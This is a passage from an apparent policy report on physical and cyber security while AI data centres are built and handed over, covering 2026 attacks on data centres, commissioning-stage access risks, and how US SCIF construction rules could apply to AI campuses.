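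The other attack on a building site was much smaller. In July, activists from the environmental group Extinction Rebellion targeted a Microsoft data centre under construction in Amsterdam, reportedly to damage its concrete and steel (ServerNews, *Экоактивисты забросали кислотными «бомбочками» строящийся ЦОД Microsoft в Нидерландах*, 2026).

The table lists these and some of the other attacks reported in 2026.

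| When | Target | What happened | Under construction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain | Iranian drones hit two and damaged the third | No |
| About April | Oracle data centre in Dubai | An attack damaged it | Apparently not |
| July | Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam | Activists tried to damage the structure | Yes |
| October | Three Yandex data centres in Russia | Ukrainian drones hit them, disrupting services | No |
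| October | Sberbank data centre in Balakovo | Ukrainian drones hit it | Yes |
| October | Data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania | Attempted arson | Apparently not |

The Vilnius case is the least clear. Some have claimed Russia commissioned the arson, but CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service.

These attacks were all meant to destroy or disrupt, and their effects were easy to see, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone secretly tampers with a site. They do show that states now consider data centres worth attacking. The damage can also be permanent. Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of the facilities hit in March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

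Guards and fences do little against drones. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) reports that Gulf data centres had protection "against intruders but not drones and missiles". A private developer's best protection is its choice of country, made before construction begins. The Modern War Institute expects geography to protect data centres inside the United States and China from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

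War can also weaken ordinary site security. The state-backed companies building the Abu Dhabi campus took steps to protect their workers at the height of the fighting, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية (*مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, 2026). If an alert sends guards and supervisors to shelters, sensitive rooms may be left unwatched. A builder in a war zone needs a plan for locking those rooms and checking them when people return.

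### Local opposition

Most opposition to data centres has nothing to do with sabotage. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Common concerns include electricity bills, water use and noise. In Utah, the non-profit Alliance for a Better Utah sued on behalf of five residents who say they were not properly consulted about Stratos. The project shrank after public pressure and concerns from the president of the state senate. A site's security team had no reason to get involved in this ordinary political dispute.

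*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes disputes in which police have arrested residents at public meetings and local officials have received threats. Threats are serious, but they are a different problem from damage to a building site, and an arrest at a meeting does not show that someone would sabotage one. Of the cases above, only the one in Amsterdam involved protesters trying to damage a site.

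Building on federal land could change how people object to a data centre. The Trump administration is using such land partly to overcome local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Skipping local zoning saves time, but it also removes a forum where residents can object and developers can respond. Some opponents might then sue or protest at the construction entrance instead.

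Several investors and politicians claim that China is behind the opposition. O'Leary accused Alliance for a Better Utah and a consultancy of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. NPR checked the non-profit's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. That doesn't fit O'Leary's reported claim that the Chinese Communist Party had sent millions of dollars.

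The evidence of a small online campaign is better. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres while posing as Americans. The posts got little attention. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, said that the debate already existed and that he had seen no sign that the operation succeeded. OpenAI is building data centres and would benefit if people blamed China for the opposition, so its finding of no sign of success is more credible.

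Industry groups have also collected posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, but admit they can't say precisely how many come from China or its proxies, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. Some of the posts repeated stories from US newspapers. People who run foreign accounts are not necessarily working for a foreign government. Darren Linvill, who tracks influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team had not found much evidence of a coordinated Chinese effort.

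Because 71 percent of Americans oppose local data centres, opposition to one is useless as a sign that somebody might attack it. Treating opponents as suspects could also backfire, as it could with foreign-born workers. At a remote site, the person most likely to notice a strange truck by the fence may be a neighbour who never wanted the campus there.

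## What can go wrong when systems are switched on and handed over?

Near the end of construction, engineers switch on and test the power, cooling and control systems. Until then, an insider who wants to tamper with the building usually has to change something physical. Once the controllers are running, someone with the right login can change how a whole data hall operates. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, warns that an attacker who compromised the cooling, fire-suppression or access-control systems could "essentially shut down all those computers". Commissioning gives many outsiders access to these systems, often in the busiest weeks of the project.

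### The five commissioning levels

*Commissioning and Performance Validation*, from ASHRAE, a US society of heating and cooling engineers, describes five levels of testing, L1 to L5. These are unrelated to RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5. The description is part of a framework for AI data centres that ASHRAE (2026) released in June with the electrical manufacturers' association NEMA and the government laboratory PNNL.

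ASHRAE explains the tests but does not list who needs access for them. The two right-hand columns are inferences from what each test involves.

| Level | What it tests | Who probably needs access | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Components at the factory, before shipment | The manufacturer's staff and the buyer's witness | Hardware and software, off site |
| L2 | Delivery and installation on site | Delivery crews, installers, inspectors | Physical access to halls and plant rooms |
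| L3 | Whether single components and subsystems are ready to run | Electricians, makers' start-up engineers, commissioning agent | Physical access, plus logins on single machines |
| L4 | Each full system under various conditions | Commissioning agent, control programmers, suppliers' specialists | Logins that can change a whole system |
| L5 | All systems together, including during failures | The L4 team and the operator's staff | Control over the building's power and cooling |

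Far fewer people work on L5 than on L2, but each can do more harm. An installer at L2 can damage one machine, while an engineer at L5 may be able to stop the cooling for a whole building, because the test includes stopping it. An owner that vets only people who enter sensitive rooms could miss a control programmer who works from a trailer, so anyone who gets a powerful login at L4 or L5 needs the same checks as someone who works beside the racks.

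Alarms and shutdowns are also normal during L5. The owner therefore needs a written schedule that lists each test and who is running it, so that staff can tell a planned failure from an unplanned one.

### What happens when time runs short?

According to ASHRAE, builders on AI projects often start from partly finished designs, which keep changing as manufacturers release new technical details. This gives commissioning agents less chance to influence the design. The uncertainty also builds up towards the end of the project, when the team has to adjust the testing to meet the contractual delivery date. Rising penalties for late delivery add to the pressure.

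Builders used to turn over large parts of a data centre at once, and equipment often stood idle between commissioning levels until enough of it was ready to test. Now they increasingly turn over smaller blocks, with quality inspectors only just ahead of the commissioning team. Instruments and controls are often the last systems to be fully commissioned. Teams usually leave operator training until L5 is nearly complete, and by then there is often no time for it before the customer needs the hall. Operators may start work without tested methods of procedure, the step-by-step instructions for tasks on live equipment.

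ASHRAE describes professional experience without giving figures, so its account does not show how common each problem is. It addresses reliability and draws no conclusions about security, so the security consequences below are inferences, though they seem likely.

Security checks are easy to drop from a shortened test programme, because a hall with its factory passwords still in place can pass every cooling test and be ready for the customer on time. Staff will probably discover a missed pump fault within months, but they may not notice a login left in place by mistake until someone misuses it.

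Untrained operators will also depend on the contractor for longer. If only the contractor's engineers know how to restart a chiller, the operator has a good reason to leave those engineers' accounts open after handover. Operators who have never watched the systems fail during testing may find it harder to tell an ordinary fault from tampering.

ASHRAE recommends that dedicated teams fix problems while testing continues. This saves time, but if an engineer reprograms a controller after its test, the test result no longer describes what is installed. The owner needs a rule about which repairs require a new test. ASHRAE also advises teams not to move on until they have received and reviewed the test report, or at least a preliminary one from the field.

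ASHRAE also suggests finishing the controls early, so that they can record how the building behaves during L4 and L5. This would probably help security, because the records would give the operator a baseline for spotting later changes. But the controllers would then be running while more builders were still around, so the owner would have to protect them sooner.

ASHRAE also wants one central store of documents where new team members can easily find information. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises British organisations on physical and personnel security, recommends that owners share sensitive design information only with those who need it (*Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, 2023). An owner can do both with one store that has different permissions for different roles, as long as somebody has time to manage the permissions.

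### Common weaknesses before handover

The people who test a building need logins, mostly for a short time. *Cybersecurity for Facility-Related Control Systems* (2024) has some of the most detailed public rules for these logins. It is a model specification that the US Army Corps of Engineers and its navy and air force counterparts use in construction contracts, and it covers the controls for things like ventilation, lighting, fire protection and door locks. On systems whose failure would do moderate harm, temporary accounts must expire 72 hours after they are created. Other accounts expire only after 35 days without use for applications on computers, or 365 days for other devices with full account features. An ordinary account that a contractor leaves on a controller could therefore stay open for a year, so the owner should close it at handover.

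Factory-set passwords are an even simpler problem, because anyone can look up many of them. The Security Industry Association tells data centre operators to replace them, according to Data Centre Review's *Security Industry Association publishes data centre security principles guide* (2026). USACE notes that once a default password is changed, only the contractor and the site's own staff know the new one, instead of "everyone".

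Suppliers often want remote access as well. Building systems increasingly send data back to their makers, sometimes to catch faults early and sometimes because the customer pays by use. NPSA's *Adopting a security-minded approach to building automation and control systems* (2023) calls this an inherent vulnerability, and says that visiting contractors typically get little security scrutiny and may not be supervised enough. An owner who only controls access at the gate would miss the people who work on the building's systems remotely.

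*Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from six other countries, recommends switching on suppliers' remote connections only when somebody needs them. The supplier should connect to a monitored gateway, never directly to the plant's controls. The US Army Corps of Engineers is stricter during construction and bans all off-site access to contractors' temporary control networks. The ban would be difficult for a project that relied on remote experts, but ASHRAE recommends having specialists on site every day of commissioning anyway, because they solve problems faster there.

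Device inventories can also be incomplete. USACE asks contractors for one inventory before construction and another at the end, but by default these cover only networked devices and software. Late design changes and substitutions quickly make the first list outdated. NCSC's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* suggests comparing the documents with what monitoring tools find on the network, then investigating any difference. This could reveal an undocumented device, but probably not a radio that never used the monitored network.

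Electronic locks and badge readers may also be late, as Fortune says of permanent security systems in general. NPSA counts automatic access control as a building control system, so access control needs commissioning too. ASHRAE's remark about late controls is about instruments and plant, but the same schedule pressure could also delay locks.

Finally, there may be a period when nobody is clearly responsible for security. A building reaches practical completion (substantial completion in the US) when the owner can occupy it, even though small jobs remain. Pillsbury lawyers writing in Gravel2Gavel call this standard inadequate for data centres and would tie completion to every system working together under realistic loads. They are concerned with performance, but the gap between practical completion and a working hall also matters for security, because the builder may think the passwords are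 now the operator's job while the operator is still waiting for the hall to work.

Handover is harder to secure when the data centre has a tenant. NPSA warns that security becomes more complicated when several organisations are responsible for connected systems. At Abilene, deciding who may log in to the cooling controls could involve Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI. Bloomberg Government reports that data centre owners have largely set their own security requirements so far. If their contracts leave a gap, no general US rule is likely to fill it.

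### The Johnson Controls breach

Closing accounts on site does not protect the information that contractors keep in their own offices. Construction businesses attract attackers because they hold sensitive data and handle large payments, according to NPSA's *New NCSC Cyber Security for Construction Businesses guidance*. The best-documented recent example is the breach of Johnson Controls, which makes alarms, air conditioning, fire safety equipment and industrial control systems. An AI campus needs all of these, though no public information connects the breach to an AI site.

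In September 2023, ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to extort money, disrupted operations at Johnson Controls. Staff at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote in an internal memo that the company held sensitive contracts that "depict the physical security of many DHS facilities". Alvarez and Lyngaas (2023) reported for CNN, in *DHS investigating whether floor plans and other security information were exposed*, that senior officials were trying to find out whether the attack had exposed floor plans. Under the memo, staff were to assume until further notice that the contractor stored DHS floor plans, according to Dark Reading.

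Johnson Controls confirmed the attack in a regulatory filing. The Record cites a report that a criminal group had claimed responsibility and demanded $51 million. The company later confirmed that the attack had cost it $27 million and that hackers had stolen corporate data (Aerospace Corporation's *Johnson Controls says ransomware attack cost $27 million, data stolen*). It then began notifying people whose personal data was taken (Aerospace Corporation's *Johnson Controls starts notifying people affected by 2023 breach*). None of these accounts confirms that the attackers obtained floor plans.

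The theft of company data is well established, but the theft of building plans is only a possibility that worried the customer. Still, the memo suggests that DHS did not know exactly what its contractor held. An AI developer with 90 subcontractors could easily be in the same position. It would need a list of who had received which drawings, and it could require contractors to return or delete whatever they no longer needed at handover. The list should also include any records that contractors keep, as they reasonably might, for warranty work or legal disputes.

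Stolen plans would also stay useful to an attacker for a long time. NCSC points out that industrial equipment runs for many years, so information about it goes out of date more slowly than information about ordinary computer systems. An owner can change a leaked password in minutes but might have to rebuild part of the campus to move a switchgear room.

### Running some buildings while building others

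Handover happens many times on a large campus. On a hypothetical campus of eight buildings, the first is finished in month 12 and another every three months, and each starts running as soon as it is finished. The last opens in month 33, so live halls stand beside building work for 21 months. At Abilene, which also has eight buildings, live halls ran beside building work for more than a year.

In the example, the boundary between live and unfinished buildings moves six times. Each time, builders who could enter a hall freely one day should need an escort the next. Somebody has to change their badges, close their accounts and move the fence while the same crews keep working next door.

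The owner could shorten the overlap by waiting to open several buildings together. The table shows how much operating time would be lost, in building-months (one building running for one month).

| Opening plan | Live halls beside building work | Computing before month 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Each building when finished | 21 months | 84 building-months |
| Four in month 21, four in month 33 | 12 months | 48 building-months |
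| All eight in month 33 | None | None |

Opening in two groups would cut both the overlap and the early computing by 43 percent. Few developers racing to train models would accept that loss of computing, so most will need a well-protected boundary instead.

IRMI, an insurance publisher, describes the experience of engineers and underwriters at the insurer AXA XL, who warn that a fire, a water leak, a control failure or dust from a construction area can disrupt live halls. Fire suppression often isn't fully working until late in construction. At one data centre project, welding set fire to the filters in an air-handling unit and caused a loss of nearly $50 million. These warnings are about accidents, but an insider in the unfinished part of the site could cause some of the same harm on purpose.

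A fence is therefore not enough, because if one control system serves the whole campus, a login for an unfinished building might also work in a live one unless the owner separates the two buildings' controls. USACE bars contractors' temporary networks from connecting to any network not provided for the project. A sensible version of this rule for an AI campus would keep each building's controls separate until that building is handed over. Shared power and cooling plant would need extra care, because the builders may still be extending equipment that the live halls depend on. The Pillsbury lawyers advise that the contract cover access, security and coordination while construction and operation overlap.

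Developers often copy one design across a campus, and AXA XL warns that crews can repeat a single installation error dozens or hundreds of times before anyone finds it. A weak security setting could spread in the same way. But a team that hands over eight similar buildings can also apply what it learns from each one to those that follow. ASHRAE notes that the next phase may be only a few months behind, so the team has to pass on those lessons quickly.

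### What does a sound handover require?

The table lists the main checks and their limits. Most of the checks appear in USACE's specification or in British guidance, but one, testing the security systems before the computers arrive, is inferred from the order of work on AI sites.

| What to settle | Proof the operator should have | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | A list of all accounts, with the builders' accounts closed | Some simple controllers have no separate accounts |
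| Passwords and keys | A record of each password change; all copies of the keys | A password helps little if the contractor still knows it |
| Inventory and firmware | A final list, checked against the devices on site | Many building controllers cannot check their own code |
| As-built records | Drawings, settings and working backups | A backup also copies any unauthorised change |
| Security systems | Witnessed tests of locks, cameras, alarms and logs before computers arrive | Testers find only the problems they look for |
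| Remaining risk | A signed decision by a named person | A signature does not fix anything |

The order in which systems are switched on matters most for the security systems. If the door logs start working two weeks after a hall at Abilene receives its 500 or so racks, the owner has no reliable electronic record of who was near the racks during that time. It could inspect every rack or decide to trust them all. Guards and a paper log can cover a short delay, but the owner has to arrange them before the first delivery.

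USACE offers two ways to change the passwords. The contractor can change them and hand over a paper list in a sealed envelope, or it can take the site's own staff to each device after testing to change the password themselves. With the second method, the contractor then submits a record of the date, the time and who was present. This method takes longer, but it is better for a frontier AI facility because the contractor need not learn the new passwords. After acceptance, work on the controls must use government equipment or equipment that the government has individually approved, so a contractor cannot use an unapproved laptop for a warranty repair.

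Firmware is harder to verify. USACE asks for software that can check the integrity of the control system, if such software exists, but acknowledges that many commercial heating and cooling controls do not support these checks. As one alternative, it suggests fully independent backup plant, so that the failure of one controller does not affect the other, but warns that this costs more. Data centres already have a lot of spare cooling, but two units with the same model of controller could share a flaw. Servers are easier to check, since some support attestation.

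As-built records describe what the builders installed, which may differ a lot from the first drawings. USACE wants a recovery copy of each computer, along with the settings and custom programs of each controller. On some projects it also requires contractors to test the backups. Somebody should compare the records and backups with the approved design before the operator relies on them. Otherwise, an unauthorised change could become part of the official record. The complete set would be very valuable to an attacker, so it also needs close protection.

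These checks take time, but they need not all wait until the end. In US military projects, security assessment runs alongside construction so that the systems have approval by the time people move in, according to SAME (2024), the Society of American Military Engineers. NAVFAC's *Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems* (2017), a US Navy specification, says that basic security practices have little effect on a building's cost and schedule, but NAVFAC wrote the requirements itself, and the claim doesn't cover more demanding measures. USACE's newer specification is not strict enough for systems whose failure would do the most serious harm and has to be modified for them. These might well include the cooling of a very large AI campus.

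Some risk will remain after all this, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. In the US Navy, the commander of the facilities command signs the authorisation to operate building control systems, according to separate slides from SAME (2024). The US government has to accredit a SCIF, a secure room for handling certain intelligence, before anyone uses it. Power grids also have their own rules for new assets. NPSA's *Build it secure* refers to a "senior accountable security risk owner", who decides who else is responsible for security.

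On a campus like Abilene, it is less obvious who should sign. The developer knows the building best, but the AI company would lose the most if someone stole its model weights. The contract could let the developer certify the building and the cloud provider certify the computers, while a named person at the AI company decides whether to bring in the weights. That person would need the power to delay the opening, because otherwise they would have to sign in time for the planned date even if the site wasn't secure.

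The decision also needs to be reviewed later. NPSA's *SCA for planning, design, manufacture and construction of new assets* (2022) recommends a security review when construction is complete and another 12 months later, managed by someone who works for the owner or reports directly to it. On the eight-building campus, the second review of the first building would fall in month 24, early enough to change how the builders hand over the last three buildings.

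## How are classified buildings protected during construction?

The US government publishes detailed rules for protecting sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) during construction. A SCIF is a room, an area or an entire building where people may handle certain intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *ICD 705* governs SCIFs, and most of the practical rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

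Under these rules, the future user plans the security before hiring a builder, and nobody may use the SCIF until an official has approved it. An AI developer could copy both practices. Watching every worker and screening every delivery would be much harder on an AI campus, and the government uses those measures mostly on projects abroad.

### Who is responsible for security?

| Role | Main job | Who can do it |
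|---|---|---|
| Accrediting official | Approves the security plan and the design, and decides whether the SCIF may open | An official who is independent of the builder |
| Site security manager | Writes the plan, controls access and inspects the work | Someone appointed by the future user or the accrediting official |
| Construction surveillance technician | Watches workers who lack clearances | Someone with training in both surveillance and construction, and a Top Secret clearance on projects abroad |
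| Cleared American guard | Screens people, vehicles and equipment at the entrances | Someone with a Secret clearance, or Top Secret at US diplomatic posts |

According to *NAVFAC WASHINGTON CM Training* (Cofer and Rau, 2022), a set of slides for the US Navy's construction managers, none of these people may work for the construction contractor or the military agency that manages the construction. The contractor's superintendent may never also serve as site security manager. The site security manager can enter the site at any hour and has three business days to report a violation of the plan to the accrediting official.

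At Abilene, the contractor DPR ran the schedule. If a DPR employee had also run security, that person would sometimes have had to choose between stopping a crew and keeping to the schedule. Under the Navy's rule, the site security manager would instead answer to the future user, such as Oracle or OpenAI.

### Planning before the contract

A SCIF project starts with concept approval. The military command or agency that wants one must show that it has a clear need and that no existing SCIF would do. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Cofer and Rau, 2022) tells Navy planners to ask for this approval before doing anything else.

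The command then appoints a site security manager, who writes the construction security plan. *Concept to Clearance*, a presentation by the engineering firm AECOM (Brown, Ramirez and Bonham, 2026), lists the plan's headings, which include risk assessment, neighbouring spaces, document control, the buying and storage of materials, workers, and site security.

The accrediting official must approve the plan before the government awards the construction contract. Cofer and Rau warn that writing the plan just before construction is too late, because the military fixes its construction budgets three years before work starts. The site security manager therefore needs a preliminary plan by that deadline, so that the budget covers the guards, storage and inspections. If the plan changes after the contract is signed, the government may have to give the contractor more time and money.

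AI projects move much faster. At Abilene, crews were clearing land within three months of the first design meeting. An AI developer needs to settle the main security rules before contractors agree their prices, but it does not need to wait three years.

The Navy also limits how much design and construction can overlap. If the entire building is a SCIF, the Navy has to finish the design before it hires a builder. If the SCIF is only part of the building, one contractor may design and build it, but on-site construction cannot start until the accrediting official has approved the security plan. Preparatory work, such as demolition and clearing land, can go ahead before then. The second method would suit AI campuses better, since their designs often keep changing during construction.

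### Drawings, workers and site access

SCIF drawings should not show which room is the SCIF. With approval, designers can label it a "secure area" or "controlled area", much as the Soviets labelled rooms in their Washington embassy "office area". If a drawing identifies the SCIF, everyone who holds the drawing must follow the government's rules for sensitive unclassified documents and encrypt it before sending it over an unprotected network.

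Brown and colleagues recommend telling contractors to "build to the drawings", rather than telling them to build to ICD 705 and leaving them to work out the details. Fewer workers may then need to know what the room is for.

In the United States, the contractor gives the site security manager a list of everyone who will work on the SCIF. The manager checks the list and can refuse entry to anyone on it. The site should preferably have a single entrance, where guards screen people on the way in and out. The technical specifications also suggest measures such as random searches and vehicle inspections, but each project's security plan determines which are used.

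Most of these workers do not need a security clearance. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center recommends using US companies and US citizens, but also allows "US persons", which includes permanent residents and refugees. The accrediting official has to arrange extra precautions if any workers are not citizens. A private developer should not simply copy the preference for citizens, because US law generally bars employers from favouring citizens over permanent residents and refugees unless a law or government contract requires it.

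The rules are stricter for people who install and test the intruder alarms. They must be US citizens, and the government must have judged them trustworthy. An AI developer could also run extra checks on the people who install its alarms, locks and cameras, but those checks would have to comply with employment law.

The rules for classified buildings normally don't require surveillance technicians or cleared American guards at sites inside the United States. An AI developer that followed these domestic rules would not have to put trained observers beside its builders. The accrediting official can require stricter measures if the risk is high, but exceeding the standard requires a formal waiver. The rules treat location as an important guide to risk, which may not suit an AI campus in Texas that interests several foreign intelligence services.

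### What changes abroad?

Outside the United States, the rules depend on a State Department list that rates the threat from technical spying in each place. The ratings are classified, so designers may learn which precautions they need but not the rating behind them. Category III covers places with a low or medium threat. Category II covers less vulnerable buildings where the threat is high, and Category I covers more vulnerable buildings where the threat is high or critical.

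The table compares a domestic project with one abroad that is not under an ambassador's authority.

| | Inside the United States | Abroad, Category III | Abroad, Categories I and II |
|---|---|---|---|
| General construction | US citizens or US persons | US citizens, with exceptions on military sites | Same as Category III |
| Finish work | No general clearance requirement | Secret clearance | Top Secret clearance |
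| Surveillance of uncleared workers | Normally none | From the start of work on the SCIF or major utilities | Can start earlier, with work on adjacent public or office areas |
| Guards | Cleared American guards normally not required | Guards required | Guards required; cleared Americans must protect Category I sites |
| Search for spying devices after construction | Depends on the project | If the accrediting official requires it | Required in Category I, optional in Category II |

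General construction covers the foundations, structure and outer shell. Finish work includes closing up walls and fitting wallboard, and the Navy's definition also includes electrical and mechanical equipment. In a data centre, most of the fit-out would count as finish work. An AI developer that adopted the overseas rules would need security-cleared workers for some of its most labour-intensive work, and even electricians without clearances are hard to find.

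The overseas rules allow workers without clearances to do some tasks. On a new building, for example, they may install the main utility lines while surveillance technicians watch. The technicians must be present when the lines enter the building and when crews fill in the trenches. If all the contractors have Top Secret clearances, the project does not need surveillance technicians.

The standard sets no fixed ratio of observers to workers. The number of technicians depends on the size of the project, and the site security manager decides how many escorts are needed. This flexibility is sensible, but it means an AI developer cannot take a staffing figure from the standard.

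Workers without clearances must also provide personal details and, where local law allows, fingerprints. If the accrediting official allows foreign workers, the site security manager arranges checks of police and intelligence records, including the CIA's. A private developer could not arrange these checks, but it could copy the rules that every worker receives a security briefing before entering the site and that the manager records and reports any worker who leaves in unusual circumstances.

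At US diplomatic posts, the State Department must certify the security of a SCIF project before construction starts. Congress made this a legal requirement in December 1987, a few months after its hearings on the bugged embassy in Moscow.

### Buying and storing materials

Under the overseas rules, a US supplier may ship materials in the ordinary way if the site can inspect them. Staff must inspect these materials before use and then keep them in secure storage. Materials that have been bought, shipped and stored securely throughout do not need this inspection.

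If the site has no approved way to inspect an item, the item must travel under a courier's constant control or in packaging that would reveal tampering. If the courier loses sight of the shipment, it counts as compromised under the rules and nobody may use it in the SCIF.

Buyers can also protect ordinary materials by selecting them at random. In Category I and II countries, cleared US citizens may randomly pick up to 25 percent of a project's general building materials for use in the SCIF. The limit is 35 percent in Category III countries, and buyers can exceed either limit only if they can inspect each item. For example, from a delivery of 1,000 sheets of wallboard for a whole building, they could take 250 for the SCIF, so a single altered sheet would have at most a one in four chance of ending up there.

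When officials buy materials locally that they cannot inspect, they should choose at random from several suppliers, usually three or more, without warning them or mentioning the SCIF. They should take what is already on the shelf and avoid using the same supplier so often that someone could predict the next purchase.

Approved materials go into a secure storage area until the builders need them. This is usually a solidly built room with an approved lock, controlled by Americans with at least a Secret clearance. A locked, alarmed and monitored shipping container inside a secure perimeter can also serve. Inside the United States, the security plan specifies whether a project needs such storage. If it does, only people the site security manager has vetted may enter.

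An AI developer could easily use a locked container for network equipment and door controllers, and could buy some common items off the shelf without saying what they were for. Random selection would do much less to protect AI chips, because nearly all the chips delivered to a data hall are meant for that hall, and any supplier would recognise that an order for tens of thousands of them was unusual. Since no site could inspect the chips fully, the overseas rules would require secure transport all the way from an approved source.

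### Inspection and accreditation

The Navy inspects a SCIF at least once every two weeks during construction, and weekly in the last 30 days before acceptance testing. The site security manager inspects it with the contractor's quality-control manager and a government technician. They concentrate on the walls, doors and openings that separate the SCIF from its surroundings.

After construction, the same group carries out a preliminary inspection and watches the contractor test the alarms, access controls and soundproofing. The contractor has to correct any faults before the final inspection. A SCIF that fails these tests cannot be accredited until the problem is resolved.

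Cofer and Rau state that a SCIF must be accredited before or at turnover, partly because the command receiving it cannot use an unaccredited one for its intended work. The rule also means that the building's security has passed an independent check before any secrets arrive. If the schedule slips, the building cannot open until it is accredited.

The one important exception is interim accreditation, which the accrediting official can grant after a successful inspection if some documents are still missing, or before the final inspection if the documents are complete. Brown and colleagues place the installation of computers and furniture at this interim stage. Interim accreditation could weaken the rule if projects relied on it routinely, but it shows that approval can come in two steps.

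An AI developer could use the same two steps. An independent inspector would approve the empty hall and its working security systems before the racks arrived, then check the installed equipment before anyone loaded model weights. Under the Navy's rule, the hall at Abilene that OpenAI used for early training would have needed approval before OpenAI used it, although the rest of the building might not have. The Navy recommends a separate final inspection for a SCIF that occupies only part of a building, and a developer could likewise have its halls approved one at a time.

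### Which version of the rules applies?

The current version of the technical specifications is 1.5.1, from July 2021. That update concerned officers from allied countries who work in US SCIFs, so the construction rules are essentially those of version 1.5, from March 2020.

Version 1.5.1 of the standard still appears to be current, since Brown and colleagues were citing it in March 2026, but some recent accounts give the impression that a new version has replaced it. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, called that year's changes the largest update to SCIF standards in 15 years. In January 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had issued a memo that stopped agencies from reaccrediting SCIFs under older standards. It required plans for any upgrades by the end of 2025 and the work to be finished by the end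 of 2028. The lawyers may have mistaken this order to upgrade old SCIFs for a new edition of the standard.

The government withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans on 4 May 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield's briefing *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026). The property firm says that version 1.5.1 remains in force, that individual programmes now set their own timetables, and that a coming revision may also apply to existing SCIFs. In July, Fisher's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) still gave 2028 as the deadline for everyone. A company planning a SCIF now should ask its accrediting official which requirements to expect.

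### Would these rules work on an AI campus?

SCIFs range from single rooms to entire buildings, so no one size is typical. The table compares Abilene with a small hypothetical SCIF. The SCIF's floor area, workforce and equipment are assumptions, while the time is Cushman & Wakefield's estimate for most SCIFs.

| | Example SCIF | Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 10,000 square feet | 474,000 square feet in each of the first two buildings, out of eight |
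| Construction workers | 50 | 2,785 in July 2025, with a peak of nearly 5,000 expected |
| Computing equipment | A few racks | About 500 racks per hall |
| Time | 12 to 24 months or longer, from planning to accreditation | About 16 months, from the design meeting to early training |

Abilene's time is similar but doesn't include government accreditation. Stolley and colleagues estimate that accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months, although much of that can overlap with planning and construction. If accreditation added even half that time to the end of a project, an AI developer would probably look for a way around the rule. The inspector therefore needs to be involved from the start, just as the accrediting official is on a SCIF project.

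Planning and document control should work well on a large campus, because one security plan can cover many similar halls and the same rule about who may see a drawing can apply to every building. The owner can also leave the network rooms and security control room unlabelled on the drawings that most builders use.

Zoning should also work on an AI campus. The Navy advises designers to group secure rooms and to make people pass through a less secure area to reach the most secure one. A campus could have an outer fence for everyone, a second boundary around the halls, and a third around the network rooms. But data halls fill much more of a campus than a SCIF does of an ordinary office building, so the owner cannot treat the halls as small, exceptional spaces.

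Regular inspections are also feasible. If ten halls were under construction at once, visiting each every two weeks would mean five inspections a week. Each would take longer than a SCIF inspection, though the difference would be smaller for the walls than for the rest of the hall. One Abilene building has 47 times the floor area of the example SCIF but, if both are square, only about seven times the length of outer wall. Inspectors would have 47 times as much floor and roof to check, and far more openings for pipes and cables than in a secure office. They would also have to inspect the power and cooling equipment, which matters more in a data centre than soundproofing does.

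Watching every worker would be much harder. At one observer for every ten workers, the example SCIF needs five observers, while a shift of 4,000 workers needs 400. Under the overseas rules, every observer would need a Top Secret clearance and training in both surveillance and construction, which is another reason to watch only the most sensitive zones closely.

Screening has the same problem, because at 30 seconds per person a site would need 42 lanes to admit 5,000 workers in an hour. If only 400 of them enter the sensitive zones, four lanes would be enough to screen that group. Guards could search one in 20 of the others at random each day, so each worker would have about a two in three chance of being searched at least once in a month of 22 working days. That should deter some people from regularly carrying prohibited items, but it is much weaker than screening everyone.

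Copying the full standard could also waste money. Fisher, a security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, says that a space built to ICD 705 costs several times as much as an ordinary office. AFCEA, an association for defence communications and intelligence professionals, argues that ICD 705 was meant to manage risk but has become a costly compliance exercise. AFCEA's members include companies that pay for SCIFs, but an AI developer could make the same mistake by paying to soundproof its data halls while leaving the cooling controls unprotected.

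Some of the most sensitive rooms might not need to be built on the campus. The Pentagon plans to produce about 50 mobile SCIFs to help defence companies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies*). An AI developer could similarly order network rooms from a factory with a small, vetted workforce and have them delivered sealed. The factory would need its own supervision, as the Moscow embassy's precast concrete showed. The technical specifications apply the same security standards wherever a SCIF is made, and warn buyers not to assume that a manufacturer's "built to SCIF standards" label is accurate.

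## How do nuclear plants and power grids handle the same period?

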